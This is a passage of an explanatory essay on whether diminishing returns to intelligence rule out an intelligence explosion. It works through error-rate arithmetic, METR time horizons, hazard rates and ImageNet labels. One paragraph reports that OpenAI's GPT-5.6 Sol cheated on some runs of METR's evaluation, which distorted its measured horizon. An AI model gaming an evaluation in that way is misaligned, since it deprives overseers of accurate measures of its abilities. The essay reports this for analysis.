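# Do diminishing returns to intelligence rule out an intelligence explosion?

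## What is an intelligence explosion, and which returns are said to diminish?

An intelligence explosion is a run of AI progress that keeps accelerating because each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. People convinced by the idea think a machine good enough at designing machines would set one off almost automatically. Sceptics reply that further gains in intelligence yield less and less, so progress would slow down and stop.

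The sceptical reply is less precise than it sounds. Returns diminish when each additional unit of an input adds less output than the one before, so a claim about diminishing returns needs to specify both the input and the output. The phrase "diminishing returns to intelligence" specifies at most one of them.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was mainly after a theory of how the brain works, which he thought the builders of such a machine would need. His argument for an explosion fills only a few sentences. With the steps numbered, it goes like this:

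1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes every human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an intelligence explosion would follow. **This is the step Good called unquestionable.**
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

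Someone has to build the first such machine, which Good expected to happen by 2000. The steps up to 3 are hard to dispute, because a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats them at machine design. Step 4 is easier to dispute, because step 3 doesn't specify how much better the new machine is. Each machine might improve on its designer by a smaller margin than the last, and the improvement might gradually stop.

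In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument on three premises: there will be human-level AI, it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that AI will soon lead to superintelligence. He described a superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The last premise rests on the missing assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

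Chalmers thought an opponent's most promising move was to deny this thesis, and he listed some ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. More intelligent systems might not be better designers. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, intelligence never gets more than about 21% above where it started, however many generations go by. At a steady 10% per generation, it grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers pointed out that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations, not forever.

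What "10% more intelligence" means depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers noted that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He asked only for a measure that fits reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Many measures could meet that standard, so any figure for capability, meaning how well a system performs cognitive tasks, has to be reported with its scale.

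### Self-improvement without an explosion

The series that levels off at 21% does not produce an explosion, but it is still recursive self-improvement because each machine helps to make a better one. The term covers AI systems contributing to the development of better AI systems, whether or not progress accelerates as a result.

Not everyone uses the term "recursive self-improvement" this loosely. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects six decades of competing usage, including two senses from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the "maximalist" sense, an AI designs its successor by itself. In the "prosaic" sense, the AI labs' own productivity starts to compound. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the strict sense and says "we are not there yet", but it also reports that Claude wrote more than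 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. By the loose definition, then, recursive self-improvement is already well under way. Because usage varies so much, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, stopped using the term in a technical sense and asked instead how strong the feedback is.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns Good's argument into a test. The test is how much the flow of new improvements rises when AI software becomes 1% more efficient and outside inputs, such as human researchers and the computing power for training, stay fixed. If the flow rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates on its own. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth stays steady, and if it rises by less, growth tails off. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore fails if ideas get harder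 to find quickly enough, or if the loop is held up by something the machines can't supply.

They estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that a one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They put the actual figure since the arrival of coding agents at around 9% and think it has been rising. If they are right, recursive self-improvement is already happening, but the feedback is so far too weak to produce an explosion.

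Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. No physical process does this, but accelerating progress that stopped at a ceiling far above human ability would still be an explosion in the sense that worried Good.

### Growth in small numbers

A marginal return is the extra output that comes from one more unit of input. The three commonest patterns look like this:

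| Units of input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Marginal return on the fifth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Exponential output | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Logarithmic output | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Linear growth adds a fixed amount at each step, while exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor. Logarithmic growth is the inverse of exponential growth and the standard example of diminishing returns. Output rises by one each time the input doubles, so it takes 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of input to get 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of output.

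Exponential growth over time can be slow. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) calculates in a sceptical paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that intelligence growing at 2% a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would need twenty. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have meant something faster, called hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Chalmers quotes an old example about computing speed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. However many doublings there are, they take less than four years in total.

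Real quantities can follow such a curve for a while and then stop. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960, a hyperbola fitted to the trend, predicted an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Three relations behind one phrase

"Diminishing returns to intelligence" can refer to any of three relations, and evidence about one of them may have no bearing on the others.

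**Effort to capability** is the relation between the work put in and the skill gained. Someone learning to type may double their speed in the first month of practice and gain only a few words a minute in the tenth.

**Capability to practical value** is the relation between skill and the benefits it brings outside tests, such as money, health, knowledge or finished work. For example, a driver needs eyesight sharp enough to read a road sign in time. A small improvement that brings someone up to that level helps their driving a great deal, while a large improvement beyond it helps rather little.

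**Capability to the speed of further improvement** is the relation between skill and how fast that skill improves. A child who can read picks up new words from books, and those words make the next book easier. Skill at typing hardly helps in this way, since a fast typist doesn't improve any faster than a slow one.

An intelligence explosion depends both on how much capability research effort produces and on how much that capability speeds up further improvement. Thorstad has good evidence that the returns to research effort fall. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds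 that the decline comes from the problem itself, so it would continue even if machines did the research.

That seems right, but it doesn't settle the question. Chips kept improving over those four decades because the industry kept adding people and money to make up for the falling productivity. In an AI feedback loop, some of the added effort would come from the AI itself. Returns would diminish steeply if each new generation took twice as much research as the one before. But if each generation also did research three times as fast as the last, and the first new one took twelve months, the next would take eight, the one after that a little over five, and the whole infinite series would fit within three years. If each generation worked only one and a half times as fast, with the research just as difficult, the gaps would be twelve months, sixteen, then more than twenty-one, and progress would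 keep slowing.

How much an intelligence explosion would matter depends on its practical value. Chalmers distinguished a capacity that amplifies itself, for which he suggested programming ability, from the capacities people care about, such as doing science or bringing about peace. The latter would explode only to the extent that they correlate with the self-amplifying one, and he thought the correlation more plausible for science than for happiness. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between "narrow" capabilities, which feed back into AI research, and "broad" ones, which raise economic output. They consider it possible that AI could improve rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, without a matching acceleration in the wider economy. Practical value does feed back into AI progress, because AI that earns money pays for more chips and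 more chips make for better AI, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that route to be slower.

### The sceptical intuition

*Why do people think intelligence will be easy?* states the sceptical case clearly and informally, in a question posted on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. It says the belief that returns on cognitive investment would not diminish, or would diminish only gently, comes up often, and calls that belief "a bit baffling/absurd honestly". It gives two intuitions for the opposite view.

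One is about accuracy. A system that answers yes-or-no questions no better than a coin toss is right 50% of the time. Suppose its accuracy rises to 75%, then 87.5%, then 93.75%. These steps are equal in that each halves the errors, and the author counts each as one bit. But each step corrects fewer answers than the last. Over 1,600 questions, the first turns 400 wrong answers into right ones, the second 200 and the third 100.

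The author also noted that gains can grow with equal steps, as when accuracy doubles from 6.25% to 12.5%, 25% and 50%, adding 100 right answers, then 200, then 400. The author concluded that returns may depend on where along the curve a system stands. However, the steps in the first list are halvings of error, while those in the second are doublings of success. Neither list shows how much effort each step takes, and the returns in the first look like they shrink only if accuracy is valued by the number of right answers. One reply on the forum rejects that measure, arguing that going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy lets a reasoner plan about ten times further ahead with the same overall risk of error.

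The other intuition is that because humans dominate the planet largely through their intelligence, natural selection should have favored more of it until more stopped helping. The author allows that selection worked under constraints, such as the calories a large brain burns, the width of the birth canal and the need to build on the existing brain. Still, returns must diminish somewhere, and the author asks why anyone is confident that this point lies far beyond the smartest humans. The usual reply is that these constraints don't apply to computers in the same way, so the point where evolution stopped is little evidence of where machines would have to stop.

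## Does cutting errors from 10% to 1% to 0.1% bring less and less?

The answer depends on how progress is measured. If a system gets 10% of its steps wrong, cutting the error rate to 1% raises its accuracy by nine percentage points. Another tenfold cut, to 0.1%, adds 0.9 points, and the next adds 0.09. On a graph of accuracy, this progress must flatten out because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Engineers often rate machines by their mean time between failures. On that scale the same progress looks steep, as the average gap between failures grows from 10 steps to 100, then 1,000, then 10,000.

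Percentage correct suits an exam, where each question is marked separately, while time between failures suits work in which one mistake ruins everything after it, such as a long calculation.

### How far a chain of steps gets

Suppose a task consists of N steps, the system gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all N right is p^N. To find the longest task the system completes with probability s, set p^N = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives

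N = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps to the first error | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 6,931 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the number of steps in the chain a system can complete half the time (the 50% column) is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so each tenfold cut in errors makes the chain about ten times longer. In the LessWrong question, errors halve three times as accuracy rises from 50% to 93.75%, and each halving roughly doubles the chain, from 1 step to 2.4, 5.2 and 10.7.

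The formula leaves out the effort needed to reduce errors. If each tenfold cut in errors took a hundred times as much work as the last, chains would still get ten times longer, but the work required would soon become prohibitive. The arithmetic shows only that a flattening accuracy curve doesn't imply a flattening ability to finish long tasks.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to show how accuracy gains can shrink while chain length keeps doubling. For the 50% chain to double in every period, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, per-step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that progress in the field was slowing.

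### An experiment on pure execution

A system can fail a long task because it lacks some knowledge, plans badly, or slips while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the slips, so they gave the models the knowledge and the plan. Each prompt contained the knowledge in a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The researchers provided the plan by supplying a word at every turn, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

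They ran the task on two families of open models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4 to 27 billion, and told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per step, so accuracy on the first step was a poor predictor of accuracy on later steps.

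The larger models lasted for many more steps than the smaller ones, even though accuracy on the first step was already almost perfect. The gains didn't seem to shrink as the models grew, but Sinha and colleagues chose not to fit a scaling law to them because each model family had at most four sizes.

Accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. This could have been because the text the model had to process was getting longer, or because it contained the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to include wrong totals at a rate they chose, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell as the rate of errors in the history rose. Increasing model size didn't eliminate this effect, which the researchers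 call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the likeliest way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

Reasoning before answering kept earlier errors from making later answers less accurate. Qwen3 models trained to reason first were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the history were all wrong or all right. Deleting earlier turns also helped the models that don't reason first, but telling them to check their own answers helped only partly.

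The last test measured the most words a model could add up in one go with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. Among reasoning models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, these results correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%. GPT-5's per-step accuracy is less than a fifth of a percentage point higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its chain is eighteen times as long.

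Adding up numbers is a toy task, and Sinha and colleagues treat success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. An agent booking a flight has many possible actions, several acceptable plans and some chance to undo a mistake. The researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of AI agents, so that effect isn't limited to the toy task.

When one error makes further errors more likely, the average error rate over a long run doesn't determine how far a system gets before its first mistake. If errors occur independently at a rate of 1% per step, half of all runs get through 69 steps without one. If the same number of errors comes in bursts of ten, a burst begins only about once in a thousand steps, and half of all runs get through almost 700.

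### From steps to human hours

Real work rarely divides into equal steps, so METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' relevant experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a task's length is the typical time of those who succeed. METR then runs the AI six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

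METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling every seven months. But it wasn't obvious why an agent that could do an 8-hour task should fail at a 16-hour one, which looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing at the next moment, given success so far, stays the same throughout a task. This is the chain of steps again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

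If Ord is right, the 50% horizon is like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and we can use it to calculate the horizon at any other level of reliability. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 as long, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700 as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

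This only partly supports the sceptic. An agent with a one-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute, so very low error rates on longer tasks are a long way off. But if horizons double every seven months, each further tenfold cut in errors takes the same time, about two years.

People didn't fit the constant-hazard pattern. In METR's data, their success rate fell to about 50% at an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, it would have fallen to about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at repairing their mistakes, or that the data might mix strong and weak performers.

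### Does the hazard fall during a task?

In February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−at^k). Here a sets the overall level of the hazard, and k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), falls (k < 1) or rises (k > 1) as the task goes on. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Over the years the models had improved by lowering the hazard at every moment, while its shape hardly changed.

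The shape parameter k makes a large difference to success rates far from 50%. Suppose three agents each succeed half the time on one-hour tasks. On an eight-hour task, the agent with a constant hazard succeeds 0.4% of the time, the agent with k = 0.6 succeeds 9% of the time, and the agent with the human value of k succeeds 22% of the time. On short tasks, the order reverses. The agent with a constant hazard is 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds, but the agent with k = 0.6 is that reliable only on tasks of up to 3 seconds.

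METR's curve, which has a different mathematical form, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer. He concludes that nobody knows how long a task current agents can do with 99% reliability, which is a serious gap because much useful work needs at least that reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks to do so, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

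Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve can't establish a falling hazard, because each point averages over tasks of the same length but different difficulty. If at every length half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of ten minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, the agent completes 74% of the ten-minute tasks and 47% of the one-hour tasks. A constant hazard that gave 74% at ten minutes would give only 17% at one hour, so the hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

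Failures do cluster on particular tasks. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a similar finding by Merlet Echavarría, who required success in four out of four runs and found that the 50% horizon became about 2.3 times shorter. It would have become four times shorter if failures occurred at a constant rate throughout a task and were equally likely on all tasks of the same length.

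Repeated runs of the same task contain more information than the curve. Under a constant hazard, the chance of completing a task twice in two attempts equals the chance of completing one task of the same kind that is twice as long. If two successes are more common than one success at double length, the hazard must be rising. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no sign of a falling hazard in any of the formal analyses. For nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard. None of the ten showed this result when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed while being timed.

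Even with repeated runs, we have to assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one given number and adds another. Qwen3-8B got 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the first 48 by more than 31 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

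So a long task isn't just several short ones in a row, at least for these two models on this kind of problem. We don't yet know whether the same is true of METR's software tasks. Until we do, Ord's revised view has no more support than his original one as an account of what happens inside a task. Both can still summarize how often agents finish tasks of a given length.

If a model's hazard falls tenfold at every moment of a task, its 50% horizon grows by a factor of 10^(1/k). That is tenfold for a constant hazard (k = 1), about 46-fold for a falling hazard with k = 0.6, and only about threefold for a rising hazard with k = 2. The next tenfold cut multiplies the horizon by the same factor again. A rising hazard therefore makes each cut less effective than it would be under a constant hazard, but it doesn't make later cuts less effective than earlier ones.

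Returns on long tasks would diminish if further progress left some kinds of error untouched. If one step in a thousand requires something a system can't do at all, half of its runs will fail within 693 steps, however reliable it becomes on the other 999. A sceptic who wants to argue for diminishing returns in long tasks should look for errors like these rather than argue from the shape of the accuracy curve.

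### What checking and recovery change

The formula also treats the first error as fatal, and in most work it isn't. A programmer runs the code, sees it crash and tries again. Suppose a system gets a step wrong with probability e, a check catches a fraction d of the wrong steps, and the system redoes a step until it passes. If the check never rejects correct work, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

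u = e(1 − d) / (1 − ed),

and the length of the chain becomes N = ln s / ln(1 − u). With an error rate of 1% and a check that catches nine errors in ten, the 50% chain grows from 69 steps to 687. The check is worth about as much as a tenfold improvement in the worker.

Periodic checks help even when nobody can check single steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a system has roughly one chance in a thousand of completing 693 steps without an error, so it would need about a thousand attempts on average. If it stops every 69 steps or so for a reliable check, and goes back to the last good point when something is wrong, it passes each stretch about half the time. It then needs about two attempts per stretch, or some 1,400 steps in all, which is about twice as many as it would need if it made no errors.

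Zhao has some evidence that such restarts work on AI models. When he gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct 24th value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. But someone or something had to supply the correct value. Tests can do this for much software. Where a wrong answer is hard to tell from a right one, d is close to zero and checking barely lengthens the chain. A check that misses the same errors as the worker has the same weakness, which may be why asking models to verify their own answers only partly worked for Sinha and colleagues.

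### The latest horizons, and how far to trust them

GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, and GPT-5's was around 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January she expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, but by March she thought that was much too low.

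By then the measurements had become very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to be hard for the model. In May METR added a warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. According to the trade publication R&D World, counting those runs as failures, METR's usual rule, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't regard any of the three as a sound measurement.

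METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a model is equally likely to fail at any point in a task, that pace would cut errors tenfold every year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the models did less well on new tasks that call for judgment.

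The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer.

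Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always take the same amount of improvement either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 earlier tasks was for AI and compared that with the time people needed. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, early in the rise on METR's graph, therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

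The tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and, in the original collection, automatic scoring. The human times are for people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced employee. METR finds similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

### An endless horizon

As accuracy approaches 100%, the time between failures goes to infinity. A program that never made a mistake on the running-total task could keep adding forever. Its horizon on that task would be unlimited, but it would be no better at anything else than it was on the first step. Pocket calculators are already close to this. When METR measures horizons, it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so that repetition doesn't count as a longer horizon.

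An infinite time horizon on METR's harder tasks would mean far more, since a system that had one could finish any task that skilled people can finish given enough time. It still wouldn't show unlimited intelligence, because the scale consists of tasks that people can do and can't measure ability beyond that.

Cunningham and colleagues use a strict definition of an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. If capability means time horizon, a model could meet that definition just by reaching an error rate of zero, because its time horizon would then be infinite.

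## What do recognition tasks show about the last few percentage points?

One commenter on *Why do people think intelligence will be easy?* argues against diminishing returns using the example of recognising everyday objects. The commenter thinks people correctly recognise chairs, pencils and doors more than 99.9% of the time. By this account, at 99% they would make noticeable mistakes and have trouble with long tasks, and at 90% they could hardly function in society.

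Suppose someone has to recognize 1,000 objects a day. Raising their accuracy from 90% to 99% spares them 90 mistakes a day and turns a severe disability into clumsiness. Raising it to 99.9% spares them nine more and ends the clumsiness. Another tenfold cut in mistakes would leave one every ten days instead of one a day, and hardly anyone would notice. In this example, greater accuracy matters a great deal until mistakes are rare enough not to get in the way, and very little past that threshold.

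A threshold appears whenever the task has a fixed length. If making dinner requires identifying 50 objects, and one mistake spoils the meal, the cook succeeds 0.5% of the time at 90% accuracy, 61% at 99%, 95% at 99.9% and 99.5% at 99.99%. Errors compound as they do in any chain of steps, but the task stays at 50 objects however accurate the cook becomes.

Other commenters disputed the figures. One doubted that people reach 99.9%, and pointed out that someone who grabs the wrong item from a desk just puts it down and takes the right one. Another asked whether each object has a single correct category, which is also a serious problem for machine tests.

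### A screening test

Medical screening has a threshold that we can calculate. If 1% of 100,000 people have a disease, a test with 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99% of those who are ill, finds 990 of the 1,000 cases. The number of healthy people it also flags depends on its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears.

| Specificity | False alarms per 100,000 people | Share of alarms that are real, if 1 in 100 is ill | Share of alarms that are real, if 1 in 10,000 is ill |
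|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,900 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 990 | 50% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 99 | 91% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 99% | 50% |

(The false alarms are for the commoner disease. For the rarer one they are about 1% higher.)

Each tenfold cut in false alarms multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by ten. For the more common disease, three such cuts raise the odds from 1:10 to 1:1, 10:1 and then 100:1. The share of alarms that are real rises by 41 percentage points, another 41, and then only 8. For the rarer disease, the same three cuts add about 1, 8 and 41 points, so the gains are still growing at the third cut, when those for the more common disease have almost run out.

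All four tests miss the same ten people with the more common disease, because better specificity doesn't reduce the number of missed cases. If a cheap second test can separate the true alarms from the false ones, even 50% may be good enough.

### ImageNet and the limits of its labels

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that has been the standard test of image recognition for more than a decade. A program has to sort the photographs into 1,000 classes, such as pier, barbershop or sidewinder. In the yearly competition, programs got five guesses per photograph. The winner's error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 16% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won, then to 7% in 2014 and below 4% in 2015.

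Claims that machines had overtaken people at labelling photographs began in early 2015. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested these claims in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Five members of their team trained on the image classes, then labelled 2,000 photographs over four weeks. An answer counted as correct if it named anything in the picture. On the original ImageNet photographs, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, 3 to 9 percentage points higher than the models of early 2015. The best model in the study scored 95.5%.

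People lost most of their points on animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored more than 99% and the best model 95%. This comes closest to measuring the everyday-object example, although objects in photographs are harder to recognise than a mug on one's own table. The models also did worse on newly collected photographs than on the original ones, while people did about equally well on both.

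By then many of the remaining errors were in the answer key. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a strong model had made on about 20,000 photographs. In 298 cases the model was right, the picture was unclear or the label was at fault. The title comes from a picture of an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" and which the model called "bagel". The corrections raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 150 of the remaining mistakes were blunders that most people would spot at once, such as mistaking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. The model could still improve, but it made such blunders on fewer than one photograph in a hundred.

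Faulty labels can also make progress look greater than it is. *Are we done with ImageNet?* scored recent models on a new set of labels and found much smaller gains than on the original ones. Some of the apparent progress had come from models learning the quirks of the original labels.

The most thorough check so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, for which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, the part on which researchers usually report accuracy. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the photographs showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any class.

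By their counts, 48,114 of the photographs show something from at least one class. The original label names something present in 43,964 of these, or 91.4%, so a program that never made a mistake could score no higher than that by the original labels. EVA-02, the best model in the comparison, scored 91.3%.

By the new labels, EVA-02 was still wrong on 8.6% of the photographs. To reach its original score, it must have given the same wrong answer as the label on more than a thousand of them, presumably because it had learned from ImageNet's own training labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gained five points from the corrections, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compares the situation to losing a compass, because a higher score no longer indicates a better model.

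Better labels are hard to make. In an earlier stage of the same project, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) went back to photographs on which the older model GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators. In about half of these difficult cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own.

### Speech and handwriting

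Speech recognition has a similar history. *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) reports that error rates on conversational speech were levelling off well above 10% before deep learning arrived in 2011. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its system got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded telephone calls, and that professional transcribers did no better. A few months later IBM measured a human error rate of 5.1% on the same calls, so whether machines had caught up depended on which transcribers they were compared with.

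The clearest ceiling is on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. srconstantin gives error rates of 0.7% to 0.8% for the best programs of 1998, 0.4% within five years and 0.21% within twenty. The test contains 10,000 digits, so the second halving, which took about fifteen years, corrected about 19 of them, too few to noticeably speed up mail delivery.

### What each halving of error cost

These scores don't include the effort behind them. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) estimated that effort from 1,058 papers on five kinds of task. On ImageNet, they found that computing had grown with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took 2^9, or 512, times as much computing. The 95% interval for the power was 7 to 13.9, which means a halving could have taken anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times as much. In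 theory the power could be as low as four, and a halving would then take only 16 times as much.

Mind Matters (2021) quotes a later article by the same team, which reports that by 2018 a model called NASNet-A had halved AlexNet's error rate using more than 1,000 times as much computing.

Better algorithms can replace some of this computing. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of algorithmic progress was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing. At that pace, better algorithms alone would halve the error rate about every eight years. But they cautioned that this progress might help less at the cutting edge, or might itself require more computing.

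They also worked out what further progress would cost if nothing else changed. The best ImageNet error rate at the time was 11.5%, counting only a program's first guess. Reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times as much computing and cost some $100 billion, and reaching 1% would cost $10^20. They meant these figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and didn't expect anyone to spend such sums.

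The projection that a 5% error rate would cost $100 billion is based on the original labels. If a perfect program has an error rate of more than 8% by those labels, no amount of computing could reach 5% just by recognising objects better. When Shankar and colleagues accepted any correct object as an answer, the best model they tested already had an error rate of 4.5%.

Bad labels may also have made each halving of the error rate seem to require more computation than it did. If they add a constant 8 points to every error rate, a fall from 40% to 20% is really a fall from 32% to 12%, which is more than a halving. The effect would vary between models, since some learn to repeat the faulty labels. The newer studies are a reason to distrust the ninth power as a law about recognition, but they don't supply a better figure. Even the theoretical minimum of 16 times the computation per halving would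 be a large increase for another 19 digits.

### When one mistake can kill

A 2018 post on Freedom to Tinker (2018), a technology policy blog, turns this kind of progress into a model of value. Let a right answer be worth R and a wrong one W. At an error rate of e, the average decision is worth

R − e(R − W).

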